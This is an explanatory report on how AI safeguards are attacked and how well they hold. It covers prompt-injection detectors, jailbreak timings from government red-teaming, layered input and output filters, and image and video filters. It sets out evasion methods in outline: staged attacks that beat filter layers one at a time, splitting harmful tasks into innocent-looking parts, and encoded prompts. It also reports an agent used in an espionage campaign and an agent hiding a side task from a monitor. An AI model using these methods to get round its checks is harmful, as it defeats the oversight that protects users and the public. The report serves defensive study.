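The search beat three of the four detectors at least 90% of the time. It beat PIGuard only 71% of the time, but with PIGuard running, the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks. Few companies would accept that drop, and PIGuard might stop fewer attacks if they adjusted it to raise fewer false alarms.

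Nasr and colleagues still think detectors are worth having, since they are easy to install and block some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. The table supports this for PIGuard, which stopped the static template completely, and partly for Protect AI's detector. PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor barely reduced that template's success, so even a buyer who only wants to stop crude attacks has reason to test a detector on them first.

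#### People against the search

The contestants and the search both attempted the same 29 scenarios. At least one contestant succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the humans, because hundreds of people could try each scenario and the search ran once. Of the three contestants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two scored lower than the search.

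Most individual submissions failed, though. On one task with PromptGuard, between 1% and 24% of submissions worked, depending on the model. The success rate by scenario can still be 100%, because a scenario counts as broken after one success. For five of the six models, the share of submissions that worked was higher with PromptGuard than without it. This probably doesn't mean that the detector helped attackers, because people submitted different attacks in the two versions, but it doesn't suggest strong protection either.

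#### How realistic were the attackers?

The automated attackers had advantages that a stranger sending a malicious email would lack. The search-based attacker received the detector's verdict and confidence score after each attempt, and the reinforcement-learning attacker had the methods section of each defence's paper. The 12 defences don't include the large commercial classifiers described earlier, so their failure doesn't establish that those systems would fail too.

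Anyone can download PromptGuard or Protect AI's detector and read its scores in private. Successful attacks often didn't need many queries either. Against the four detectors on Gemini, the median successful search took 21 to 46 queries, depending on the detector, though these medians exclude searches that never succeeded. The contestants, who didn't know whether a defence was present, still beat every challenge.

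### Why planted instructions are hard to filter

One text that passed Protect AI's detector looked like a routine company notice about calendar changes. The harm was in the action it requested, which would be normal if the right person had asked for it. The text contained nothing hateful or secretive, and it didn't tell the model to ignore the user.

Even a disguised request for help with a weapon usually contains content related to weapons, but planted instructions can call for almost any routine assistant task, such as sending an email or deleting a file. Whether those instructions are an attack depends on who wrote them and what the user wants, which a detector can't determine from the text alone.

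Suppose that for every planted note asking an assistant to email a colleague, there are 1,000 genuine notes with the same wording. The detector must give all 1,001 the same score, so it can block all of them or none. Better training data can't change that. Real attacks are rarely identical to genuine notes, but an adaptive attacker has a strong incentive to make them as similar as possible, and the more similar they are, the more genuine notes the detector must block to catch them.

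The alternative is to limit what the model may do with untrusted text, whatever the text contains. In "plan-then-execute" designs such as CaMeL, the system chooses its steps before it reads any outside material. If the user asks for a summary of the inbox, the plan includes reading and summarising but not sending, so the system has no step that would carry out a planted instruction to forward messages. The planted text could still make the summary wrong.

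Nasr and colleagues did not test these designs because the attacks were guaranteed to fail in most of their chosen scenarios. Such a guarantee is much stronger protection than a high detection rate, but it is possible for fewer tasks. For example, an assistant told to "do whatever my manager's email asks" can't plan its actions before reading the email.

### Hours to a universal jailbreak

The best outside evidence on the safeguards of leading commercial models comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body founded in 2023. It works with AI companies to attack their systems and then helps fix the weaknesses it finds. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards the Institute had tested. These jailbreaks reliably produced forbidden information that was about as accurate as the output of a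 similar model without safeguards.

The time needed to find them varied widely. For biological misuse, an expert needed 10 minutes with one model and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, with another released six months later. The Institute expects a novice to need far longer.

The 40-fold figure compares only two models, so it doesn't show a trend across the industry. The tasks also differed. The 10 minutes covered finding and applying a publicly known attack, while the seven hours went into inventing a new one. Part of the increase therefore reflects only that the second company had blocked a known attack, which is real progress but can be made only once per attack. UK AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* also warns that the comparison measures how often the model complied, not whether a novice could use the answers.

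Protection also depends on the type of harm. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the Institute's red-teaming, Davies (2025) reports that the same model took about five hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Recent models from different companies took from about 30 minutes to five hours. Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric", and it depends on the attacker, but differences this large are hard to explain by luck.

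UK AISI attributes differences in how well safeguards hold mostly to how much each company invests in defences, and in which ones. A classifier built to catch biological misuse does not catch fraud. Harms with few legitimate uses are also easier to block without annoying other users. Even within one category, models answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak.

Greater capability has not by itself made models robust to attack. In data from a public attack competition, models' scores on a difficult science test explained less than 10% of the variation in their robustness (R² = 0.097). Capability can even help the attacker, because if a model understands an obscure language or code that its monitor doesn't, the attacker can use it to communicate with the model undetected.

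### What happened in 2026

In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Its later results come mostly from pre-release tests of particular models and concern cyberattacks more than biology.

| Model | Result from the Institute's red-teaming |
|---|---|
| Unnamed model, 2024–25 | Biology: 10 minutes, using a known attack |
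| Unnamed model, six months later | Biology: over 7 hours, using a new attack |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Cyber: 6 hours |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Hours for single replies, days for agents |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Cyber: often within hours, with privileged access |

The GPT-5.5 jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied, including in long sessions where the model acted as an agent. According to the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration error prevented the Institute from checking whether the final version worked. The Fable 5 result comes from Anthropic's model card, as cited by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a think tank.

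GPT-5.6 shows the difference between static and adaptive tests within a single product. OpenAI's system card describes an automated search for universal jailbreaks that used more than 700,000 GPU hours, or about 80 years on one chip. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of tasks on a cybersecurity benchmark under the best jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's capability. The success rate under the jailbreak was 10.0% with the early safeguards switched on and 0% after further fixes.

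That zero applies to one known attack. The Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of its testing, and these also appeared to leave the model's abilities intact. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each one, but the Institute expected that more testing would reveal similar jailbreaks. Its testers could read the exact policy, the safety monitor's reasoning and the classifiers' verdicts in real time, none of which an ordinary attacker would see. Outsiders would therefore probably take longer than the "within hours" estimate.

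The companies report further improvement since then. OpenAI says that on its own cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The refusal rate reflects only the model's training, before any filter acts. OpenAI also retested Astra on jailbreaks from earlier rounds and ran new automated attacks against it. Only the new attacks can show how hard it is to find another jailbreak that works, because the retests can only confirm that known ones have been fixed.

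People use "jailbreak" both for a trick that produces one rude reply and for a method that lets someone use a model for weeks of hacking. Anthropic has drafted a scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is, which would make jailbreak reports easier to compare. Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, but that is only reassuring if skilled people tried hard to find one.

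### Every defence falls, or the cost is rising?

UK government publicity described the Institute's 2025 findings as "huge strides". Davies, looking at much the same numbers, thinks the field is "a long way from cracking it", because attackers become more sophisticated whenever defences improve. Both can be right, since the government's claim is about how much effort it takes to break the safeguards and Davies's is about whether they can be broken at all.

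There is good evidence that bypassing safeguards against biological misuse took increasing effort in 2025. Anthropic's tests of its classifiers also support this, since the one serious breach of the final system took 30 hours to find. The times reported in 2026, six hours for GPT-5.5 and "within hours" for its successor, don't show a continued rise. However, they concern cyber misuse, where the defences were newer and there is more legitimate work to avoid blocking. On OpenAI's own static tests, the GPT-5.6 monitors caught 94.8% of the biology examples and 80.6% of the cybersecurity ones.

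Seven hours is a bigger obstacle for some attackers than for others. At $200 an hour, 10 minutes of an expert's time costs about $33 and seven hours costs $1,400. A criminal group could easily afford that, but it would put off a casual attacker and probably most novices, who would need much longer and might lose their accounts while trying.

A serious cyberattack takes many steps, as does building a weapon, but the group would need to find only one universal jailbreak, which would work on most of those steps until the company noticed and blocked it. How quickly the company detects and fixes a jailbreak therefore matters nearly as much as how many hours it takes to find one.

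Making attacks harder gives less protection against planted instructions. The attacker can rehearse on a private copy of an agent, where no provider is watching for suspicious accounts, and then put the finished text on a page that thousands of other people's agents will read. Tens of automated queries are little effort for an attack with that reach. The claim that every defence falls is the better guide here, and companies should assume that some planted text will get through and restrict what an agent can do.

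Safeguards that only delay access to dangerous knowledge can still be valuable. UK AISI argues that the cost of building a model with any given ability keeps falling, so unprotected models will eventually have the abilities that only the leading ones have now. Strong safeguards on the leading models give governments and others time to prepare. But attackers can choose which company's model to target. If one company's model takes five hours to break and a comparable one takes 30 minutes, the safeguards delay an attacker by only 30 minutes.

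## Does adding layers multiply the protection?

Determined attackers can usually get past a single safeguard, so the protection from adding layers depends largely on whether they miss the same harmful requests. Suppose a service has three layers that each miss 10% of harmful requests. If the misses are independent, meaning that getting past one layer doesn't change a request's chance of getting past the others, then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%, of harmful requests pass all three. If all three layers miss the same requests, 10% get through and two of the layers add no protection.

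Real systems fall somewhere in between. For layers A, B and C:

share that passes = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed) × P(C misses, given that A and B missed)

If B misses half of what A missed, and C misses half of what remains, 2.5% of harmful requests pass. That is 25 times as many as would pass if the layers failed independently.

Some overlap in what filters miss is normal, because the requests that get past one tend to be the hard ones. In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) ran 1,097 jailbreak prompts through Llama Guard 2, sent the ones that passed to models altered to answer harmful questions, and had the same filter check the answers. About 34% of the prompts passed the first check. With the smallest model, 59% of the answers then passed the second, so roughly 20% of the prompts got through both. If only 34% had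 passed the second check, as in the first, about 12% would have got through both. Some of the answers that passed may have been harmless, so these figures may overstate the overlap.

Layers that use different inputs should miss fewer of the same attacks, which is why pairing a text classifier with Anthropic's activation probe worked better than pairing it with a second text classifier.

Adding filters can reduce missed attacks but increase false refusals. If three filters each wrongly block 1% of harmless requests, and those errors are independent, together they block 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. If all three wrongly block the same requests, the total stays at 1%. The independence that makes layered filters most effective against attackers therefore also produces more false refusals. A provider that wants to keep the total at 1% has to raise each filter's threshold for blocking, which makes each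 filter miss more harmful requests.

### Breaking the layers one at a time

Multiplying the miss rates also assumes that an attacker has to beat every layer at once. Suppose each of three layers misses one attempt in 1,000. An attacker making random attempts would need about a billion to get one past all three, which would take 32 years at one attempt per second. An attacker who can work on one layer, keep what worked and move on to the next needs only about 3,000 attempts, or 50 minutes at the same rate.

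This shortcut works only if the attacker can tell which layer stopped an attempt, and if the methods that get past each layer still work when combined in one request. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these conditions are realistic. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, ran the study with researchers from UK AISI.

The researchers built a pipeline from public models, with an input filter and an output filter around Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open model. Many simple attacks got past the ready-made guard models they tried as filters. Google's ShieldGemma did best among those, but Gemma 2, the ordinary language model it was built from, did better with just a written prompt and a few examples. They set the thresholds so that every pipeline refused 15% of harmless requests. That rate is too high for any product, so the test favoured the defence.

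They then attacked the Gemma 2 pipeline with ClearHarm, a set of requests that have no innocent use, and counted only answers with the highest harm rating as successes. A conventional attack that rephrased each request up to 40 times succeeded 0% of the time, compared with 71% for a staged attack that dealt with the layers separately and then combined the results.

The 71% comes from the best of four versions of the attack. Developing the attack took 507 hours on a high-end chip, or about $1,500 at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour. The layers still gave some protection. The combined attack was less effective than the conventional one against the model without filters, because the parts aimed at the filters made a useful answer harder to get. A real attacker would therefore need more than the 3,000 attempts in the simple calculation.

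McKenzie and colleagues also tried a transfer attack, which they developed on a different pipeline and then used on the Gemma 2 one. It succeeded 33% of the time and took only 15 chip-hours to develop. It needed just 40 attempts per question on the target, so a provider would be less likely to notice it. However, the researchers saved time by using the target's individual filters to choose the best candidates. An attacker without access to those filters would have had to find the best candidates by trial and error on the whole pipeline.

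Their recommendations follow from what the staged attack needs:

- Make all refusals look alike, whichever layer produced them.
- Run every request through all the layers even after one has flagged it, so that response times don't reveal where it failed.
- Keep the models used as filters, and close relatives of them, out of public hands.
- Train filters on private data so that they differ from anything an attacker can practise on.

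McKenzie and colleagues found vulnerabilities in Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 by attacking each system's components separately. When they wrote, the interface for Claude Opus 4 disclosed which component had blocked a request, and an attacker could work it out for GPT-5 over several requests. But hiding this information also makes it harder for honest users, such as someone whose biology homework has set off a filter, to rephrase the question or switch models.

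The result may not carry over fully to the strongest commercial systems. The test pipeline's output filter checked only complete answers, whereas Anthropic's checks the answer as the model writes it. The researchers expect their transfer attack to fail against that kind of filter. According to McKenzie and colleagues' summary, *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (2025), the models tested were also probably much smaller than those in commercial use.

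They kept the user's prompt away from the output filter so that text written to fool the input filter couldn't fool both. Anthropic's exchange classifier, by contrast, reads the prompt as well as the answer. The extra context helps a filter interpret the answer but also exposes it to more of the attacker's text, so designers have to weigh context against independence.

### How much a second layer adds

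A smaller University of New Brunswick study, *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026), measured the separate layers more closely. It tested two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 300 harmful behaviours. The layered defence marks each user message as data, a form of spotlighting, and adds a reminder of the model's safety obligations. It then checks the model's answer in a fresh context and replaces any answer it classifies as harmful with a refusal. In the adaptive test, another language model acted as the attacker and had up to ten attempts at each behaviour.

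| Defence | Qwen, static | Qwen, adaptive | Qwen, false refusals | Llama, static | Llama, adaptive | Llama, false refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 9.6% | 21.7% | 47.7% | 8.0% |
| Safety reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 10.8% | 8.0% | 16.3% | 22.8% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 12.4% | 7.0% | 31.3% | 13.6% |
| Layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 19.6% | 4.0% | 11.7% | 25.6% |

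The false-refusal rates come from XSTest's risky-looking prompts and would be much lower on ordinary traffic.

The layered defence had the lowest attack success throughout, but the protection from its layers didn't multiply. On Qwen in the static test, 69% of the previously successful attacks still worked with the reminder alone, and 60% with spotlighting alone. If the two measures had worked independently, about 41% would still have worked with both, giving an attack success rate of 13.9% of the behaviours. The measured rate was 18.3%, only two points better than spotlighting alone. Adding the check on the answer cut it to 9.7%. Bayoumi and colleagues explain that both input measures depend on the model obeying an added instruction, so they tend to fail together, while the check on the answer doesn't have that weakness.

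In the adaptive test on Qwen, 73% of the behaviours that got past spotlighting also got past the reminder. If the two layers had failed independently, the figure would have been 60%, because the reminder failed on 60% of all the behaviours. The weakness of both layers was a bigger problem than this extra overlap.

The results for Llama show a different weakness. The defence depends on how well the model judges its own answers. Between the static and adaptive tests, the attack success rate rose by 35 points on Qwen but by less than 8 on Llama. However, Llama did nearly as well with the reminder alone, and the difference between 16.3% and 11.7% could be due to chance.

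#### A gate that switched off the other layers

Bayoumi and colleagues had first tried to limit false refusals for ordinary users by adding a classifier as a gate, which applied the other protections only to prompts it flagged as risky. The gate passed 116 of the 300 harmful prompts as safe, and these produced 73% of the successful attacks on that design. Although the system had more than one layer, any harmful prompt the gate missed faced no protection beyond the model's own training. The researchers removed the gate and accepted more false refusals.

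Anthropic's two-stage filters carry the same risk, which is a good reason to keep the first stage's threshold low.

#### Does hiding information help?

On a sample of 100 behaviours, the attacker beat the layered defence on Qwen 48 times when it could read the replies and 41 times when it learned only that each attempt had failed, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Bayoumi and colleagues conclude that making refusals less informative is unlikely to help much, which seems to contradict McKenzie and colleagues' advice.

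The two studies tested different attackers. Ten fresh attempts can succeed even if the attacker learns nothing from the failures. At 9.7% per attempt, ten independent tries would work 64% of the time, more than the 45% measured. The attempts aren't really independent, because some behaviours are harder to obtain than others. The staged attack ran a long search that relied on a signal from each layer, so hiding that signal should slow it considerably. Secrecy therefore helps against a determined attacker but does little to stop someone who simply tries again.

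### Harmful tasks in harmless parts

Some requests pass every layer because they are harmless on their own. An attacker can split a harmful task into parts that ordinary users also ask for, then combine the answers elsewhere. Passing each part is the correct decision for a filter, and a second filter of the same kind will pass it too. The two filters therefore miss almost all the same attacks of this type, however good they are.

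An early demonstration, *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024), split a programming task between two models. A capable model that refuses harmful requests did the difficult but innocent part, and a weaker model that doesn't refuse them did the easy but harmful part. The capable model therefore contributed without producing anything forbidden. In the most striking pair, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together produced working code with a deliberate security flaw in 43% of cases, while neither managed much more than 3% alone. Another weak model, Mistral 7B, succeeded 24% of the time alone and 50% with Opus. GPT-4 graded the code, so the exact rates are uncertain.

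#### A real case

In September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that used its coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. The company attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the attackers' software kept track of each operation and divided it into technical tasks that looked legitimate in isolation, then gave these to Claude without the malicious context. Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

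The operators also claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms doing defensive tests. If that were true, helping would often be right. A false claim like this can defeat several layers at once because they all rely on the same text, which can't show whether the claim is true. Verified access can provide evidence from outside the conversation, so it is a more independent layer than another filter applied to the same text.

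Checks on single requests missed the campaign. Monitoring over time eventually detected its sustained activity, but only after some of the break-ins had succeeded. At the campaign's peak, Claude was making thousands of requests, often several per second, which no human team could match.

#### Tests with current agents

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) introduces DecompBench, a benchmark that measures this weakness using 253 harmful office and computing tasks, such as tampering with records and stealing data. A language model split each task into about six parts on average, and the researchers cleared the conversation between parts, as if each had come from a different account. Seven agents attempted the tasks, including ones running GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.

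| Result for six of the seven agents | Whole task | Split task |
|---|---|---|
| Agent refused at some point | 88.3–96.4% | 5.5–16.6% |
| Agent completed the whole harmful task | At most 2.8% | 42.7–68.3% |

The seventh agent, based on a small Qwen model, refused far fewer tasks to begin with. When a split task failed, it was usually because the agent made an ordinary error in using the software. Three recent guard models, including Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard, labelled about 97% of the parts harmless, and people who checked a sample nearly always agreed. Adding all three guards to the agents would therefore have changed little. The tests didn't include the account monitoring that a provider might run, which could have detected some of the sequences.

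Partial answers can also help an attacker who combines them. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) split each of 600 harmful aims into five innocent-looking questions, and a panel of language models compared how useful each tested model's combined answers would be to an attacker. GPT-5.2 partly refused 19% of the questions, the most of any model tested, but still ranked among the more useful. DeepSeek's model refused 11% outright and was less useful. The models differ in other ways, but a partial refusal may still contain a usable piece, unlike a full one. The safe overviews that safe-completion training encourages could therefore help someone collecting such pieces as well as ordinary users.

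Within the Qwen and Gemma families, larger models generally gave more useful pieces. Liao and colleagues offer a mathematical reason, which compares the model with an ideal one that reproduces its training data exactly. The risk here is the chance that the combined answers amount to something forbidden:

|risk with the real model − risk with the ideal model| ≤ √(k × Δ / 2)

Here k is the number of questions and Δ measures how far the model's answers diverge from the ideal ones. As models improve, Δ shrinks, so if the training data contains the pieces of a harmful plan, a better model comes closer to revealing them all. With five questions, though, the right-hand side reaches 1 when Δ is 0.4, and beyond that the bound is uninformative because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. Divergence builds up over every token, so long answers could easily push Δ past 0.4, which makes the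 experiments better evidence than the formula.

#### Can a monitor put the parts back together?

A monitor that sees all the parts can judge them together, but a longer history alone may not be enough. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) cites a test in which an agent spread a hidden side task over several code changes. Only one monitor caught it, by keeping a running record of suspicious signs as they built up, while those just given more history missed it.

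If the parts arrive in separate sessions, the monitor first has to find the ones that belong together. Ordinary search tools look for similar wording, but two steps of one plan may share no wording. Liao and colleagues trained a small model to retrieve earlier questions that serve the same purpose, then gave them to a guard model along with the new question. Guard models caught more harmful questions with this tool than with much larger search models.

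This works only if the provider can tell which questions might be connected. Suppose three accounts each ask for one part of a task. They may belong to three strangers or to one attacker, and the provider's records can be identical in both cases. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves that no monitor can distinguish the two cases from those records alone, however much computing power it has, because the difference lies in what happens to the answers afterwards.

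The provider can still block some suspicious parts, but it must limit how many harmless requests it refuses. If it can block only 1% of the harmless requests for such parts, and the attacker's requests look the same, each part has a 99% chance of passing. The chance that all six parts of a task pass on the first try is then 0.99⁶, or about 94%, and the attacker can resend any that fail.

Sun and colleagues tested ten defences on 91 tasks, allowing each defence to wrongly refuse at most 1% of requests resembling the attacker's and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. Every defence either failed to stop the attacks or exceeded those limits. On types of task that the defences had not encountered, at least 99% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt and all succeeded by the second.

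The proof doesn't rule out a defence in more favourable conditions. If honest users who ask for these parts mostly have long-standing accounts, while the attacker must use new ones, the new accounts stand out. That advantage disappears if the attacker can keep retrying. Sun and colleagues suggest linking identities more reliably, making new accounts harder to get, or restricting how people can use the answers. Each adds information or a constraint that another text filter can't provide. But stricter identity checks reduce privacy and exclude some legitimate users, and no single provider can see the parts that an attacker sends to its competitors.

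### What a fast filter can't catch in principle

Split tasks defeat filters by withholding information. Filters can also fail when they have much less computing power than the model they protect. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that some models have harmful prompts that no such filter can distinguish from innocent ones.

The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which hide a message until someone has done a set amount of computing. The usual version starts with a number r and squares it t times, keeping only the remainder after division by n each time. The result is:

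r^(2^t) mod n

As far as anyone knows, an outsider has to do the squarings one after another, and extra computers don't speed them up. The person who made the puzzle has a shortcut, because they know the two prime numbers whose product is n.

Take r = 2, n = 77 and t = 10. Squaring r ten times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 77, gives 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. Someone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can instead reduce the exponent, 2¹⁰ = 1,024, by dividing it by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60. The remainder is 4, so the answer is 2⁴ = 16. Real puzzles use primes hundreds of digits long, which an outsider can't realistically find.

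In the proof, the puzzle hides a harmful instruction inside what looks like an ordinary prompt. The model has time to solve it, but the filter doesn't, and without the solution the prompt is indistinguishable from an innocent one. The result depends on four assumptions:

- Time-lock puzzles exist. Most cryptographers believe this, but nobody has proved it.
- The filter runs much faster than the model.
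- The filter can't read the model's weights or internal states.
- The model recognises the puzzle, solves it and follows the hidden instruction.

The last assumption is the least realistic. Ball and colleagues construct a model whose behaviour they acknowledge is contrived. They argue that one counterexample is still enough, because a filter imposed from outside, for instance by a regulator, would have to work for every model. That is a good argument against a universal guarantee, but it doesn't show that a particular chatbot has prompts of this kind. The title of Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) therefore overstates the theorem.

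There is some evidence that the gap in computing power matters in practice. In their 2026 experiments, Ball and colleagues disguised jailbreak prompts with simple codes, and the share that got past Llama Guard 2 rose from 34% to between 66% and 88%, depending on the code. This fits the earlier finding that models can understand requests in forms that safety training doesn't cover. But Llama Guard 2 dates from 2024, and a newer filter could learn to decode or block all of these codes, whereas the theorem concerns puzzles that a fast filter couldn't solve with any amount of training.

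Ball and colleagues also prove a result about output filters that holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model. The proof again uses a specially built model, and it assumes that judging the harm in an answer can take far longer than either the model or the filter runs. That assumption might hold for a complicated business plan whose effects emerge years later, but it doesn't hold for a plain recipe for a nerve agent. They say output filters are easy to build when harm is easy to recognise. A model could also be made to answer only in plain language, which would leave less room to disguise harm, although the theorem doesn't cover how well that would work.

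A filter with as much computing power as the model falls outside the theorem about prompts. However, it would roughly double the cost of each request, and the provider would also have to make sure the filter itself was safe. Activation probes also fall outside the theorem, because they read the model's internal states. If a model has to decode a hidden instruction before following it, a probe may be able to detect the harmful content at that point, but the theorem doesn't show whether it would.

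Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) looked for a similar limit experimentally in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*. As they gave filters more computing power, harmful output fell and then levelled off above zero for every model they tested. But they identified harm by keywords, so some of what remained may have been harmless text containing those keywords.

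## How are image and video generators filtered, and what gets through?

Layered filters protect best when they miss different requests. Image services can use one filter to check the text of the request and a very different one to check the finished image.

### Where a request can be stopped

Before training a generator, developers can remove sexual or violent pictures from the training data. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes using classifiers for this, including to find sexual content involving minors. Removal has limits because a generator combines what it has learned. A model trained on adult nudity and on ordinary photographs of children may be able to merge the two, even if its training data contained no abusive pictures.

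In ChatGPT, a chat model reads the user's request before calling the image generator. The chat model can refuse the request or rewrite it into something harmless. A separate check on the text can also stop the request before the generator runs.

If the user uploads a photograph, a filter checks that too. For Images 2.5, OpenAI also describes analyzing the photograph and the instruction together, for much the same reason that Anthropic's exchange classifier evaluates an answer with its prompt. A holiday photo and an instruction to change an outfit are each harmless alone, but together they may be a request to undress a stranger.

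The last check is on the finished picture. When OpenAI (2025) added image generation to GPT-4o in March 2025, it used a reasoning model trained on its content policies as a monitor. The monitor must check any writing in a picture as well as the scene. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 reports that a bioweapons expert found a few generated images, such as infographics, accurate enough to help a novice. OpenAI therefore applies a version of its biology policy to images, because a filter on the chat text alone would miss instructions drawn as a diagram.

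Filtering video means checking sound as well as a sequence of images. The safety measures for OpenAI's *Sora 2*, a video generator launched in September 2025, include classifiers for prompts, output frames and audio transcripts. Checking only some frames saves computation but leaves gaps. If a filter checks one frame per second, it has a 70% chance of missing a forbidden image that is on screen for 0.3 seconds. Checking every frame of a 30-frames-per-second video would close that gap but take 30 times as much computation.

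Services add special checks for children, nudity, real people and, for legal reasons, copyrighted characters.

### Comparing a picture with forbidden concepts

The first widely used filter of this kind came with Stable Diffusion, an open-source image generator released in 2022. Its developers documented the filter poorly and disguised the list of things it blocked. Rando, Paleka and colleagues worked out what was on the list (*Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, 2022).

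The filter used CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding, and does the same for a phrase. A picture and a phrase that describes it get similar lists, so a developer can write down a forbidden concept in words and compare pictures with it. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

similarity = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

Here u is the picture's embedding and v is the concept's. To get the dot product u · v, you multiply the two lists number by number and add the results. If each list is treated as an arrow, |u| and |v| are the arrows' lengths. The score is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

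Suppose, for illustration, that an embedding had only three numbers, which stood for nudity, blood and scenery. (Real embeddings have hundreds, and few have such a plain meaning.)

- forbidden concept, nudity: (1, 0, 0)
- nude figure in a landscape: (0.8, 0, 0.6), similarity 0.8
- mutilated body in a landscape: (0, 0.8, 0.6), similarity 0

With a threshold of 0.5, the filter blocks the first picture and passes the second. More blood would not change the result, because the filter has no concept to compare the blood with.

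Stable Diffusion's filter scored each picture's similarity to 17 concepts and replaced the picture with a black one if any score exceeded that concept's threshold. A match with any of three further concepts, relating to children, made the filter stricter. Rando and colleagues found that it targeted sexual content and ignored violence and gore, and showed that it was easy to generate disturbing pictures that passed.

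Newer classifiers learn from labelled pictures instead of relying on a short list of phrases. Hive's *CSAM Detection*, for example, turns a picture or video into an embedding, deletes the original and runs a trained classifier on the embedding. OpenAI's monitor reasons about a written policy, so the company can add topics such as gore or biology by writing them into the policy, though the developer still has to decide what it covers.

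### What each layer catches

In April 2026, OpenAI tested Images 2.0 with prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures. Another model graded each picture ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus to determine whether it broke the policy. OpenAI then recorded which safety layers would have stopped it. Images 2.0 generates pictures directly in instant mode and adds reasoning and tools in thinking mode.

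| Images 2.0 | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures that broke the policy | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Of those, caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Of those, caught by the picture check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Of those, caught by at least one check | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Of those, missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |

The two checks' misses were close to independent. If they had been fully independent, about 20 forbidden pictures would have passed both checks in instant mode and 56 in thinking mode. The actual numbers were 27 and 58. The misses overlapped much less than in the text systems described earlier, probably because one check analyzes text and the other analyzes pixels.

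OpenAI emphasises another figure, the share of all generated pictures that were either harmless or caught. This was 99.1% in instant mode and 99.2% in thinking mode. In thinking mode, the chat model turns many forbidden requests into safe pictures, so fewer forbidden pictures reach the filters. But the filters miss a larger share of these than in instant mode, perhaps because the chat model has already removed the obvious cases.

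Both results depend on the grader. If it shares a blind spot with the monitor, a forbidden picture that both misjudge counts as safe.

In September, OpenAI published results by type of harm for Images 2.5. The table shows the larger breakdown for Sunburst, one of its two models, and the earlier model's failure rate on the same prompts.

| Type of request | Harmless picture | Blocked | Forbidden picture shown | Shown by Images 2.0 |
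|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 2.07% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 1.93% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% | 2.56% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | 1.51% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 1.06% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% | 2.54% |
| Wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 2.45% |
| All types | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 1.64% |

Image generators rely on blocking far more for sexual requests than for other types. Most violent requests end in a harmless picture, but only about a tenth of sexual ones do. Wrongdoing, which covers help with crimes, has the highest failure rate. About one forbidden picture of this type gets through for every four requests the filters block.

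The improvements are less certain than they look. The percentages for sexual requests are consistent with a test of 193 prompts in which one forbidden picture was shown instead of four. Those for extremism are consistent with a test of just 39 prompts, and a filter that failed 5% of the time would have about a 14% chance of a perfect score on so few. OpenAI found no statistically significant difference from Images 2.0 in how often forbidden pictures got through, for any type of harm. The test was also static, meaning that its prompts did not adapt to the system's responses.

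According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people create 4 billion images a week with its tools. If one request in 10,000 were as determined an attempt to get forbidden pictures as those in the test, a 1.09% failure rate would still let through about 4,400 a week.

### Sexual images of children

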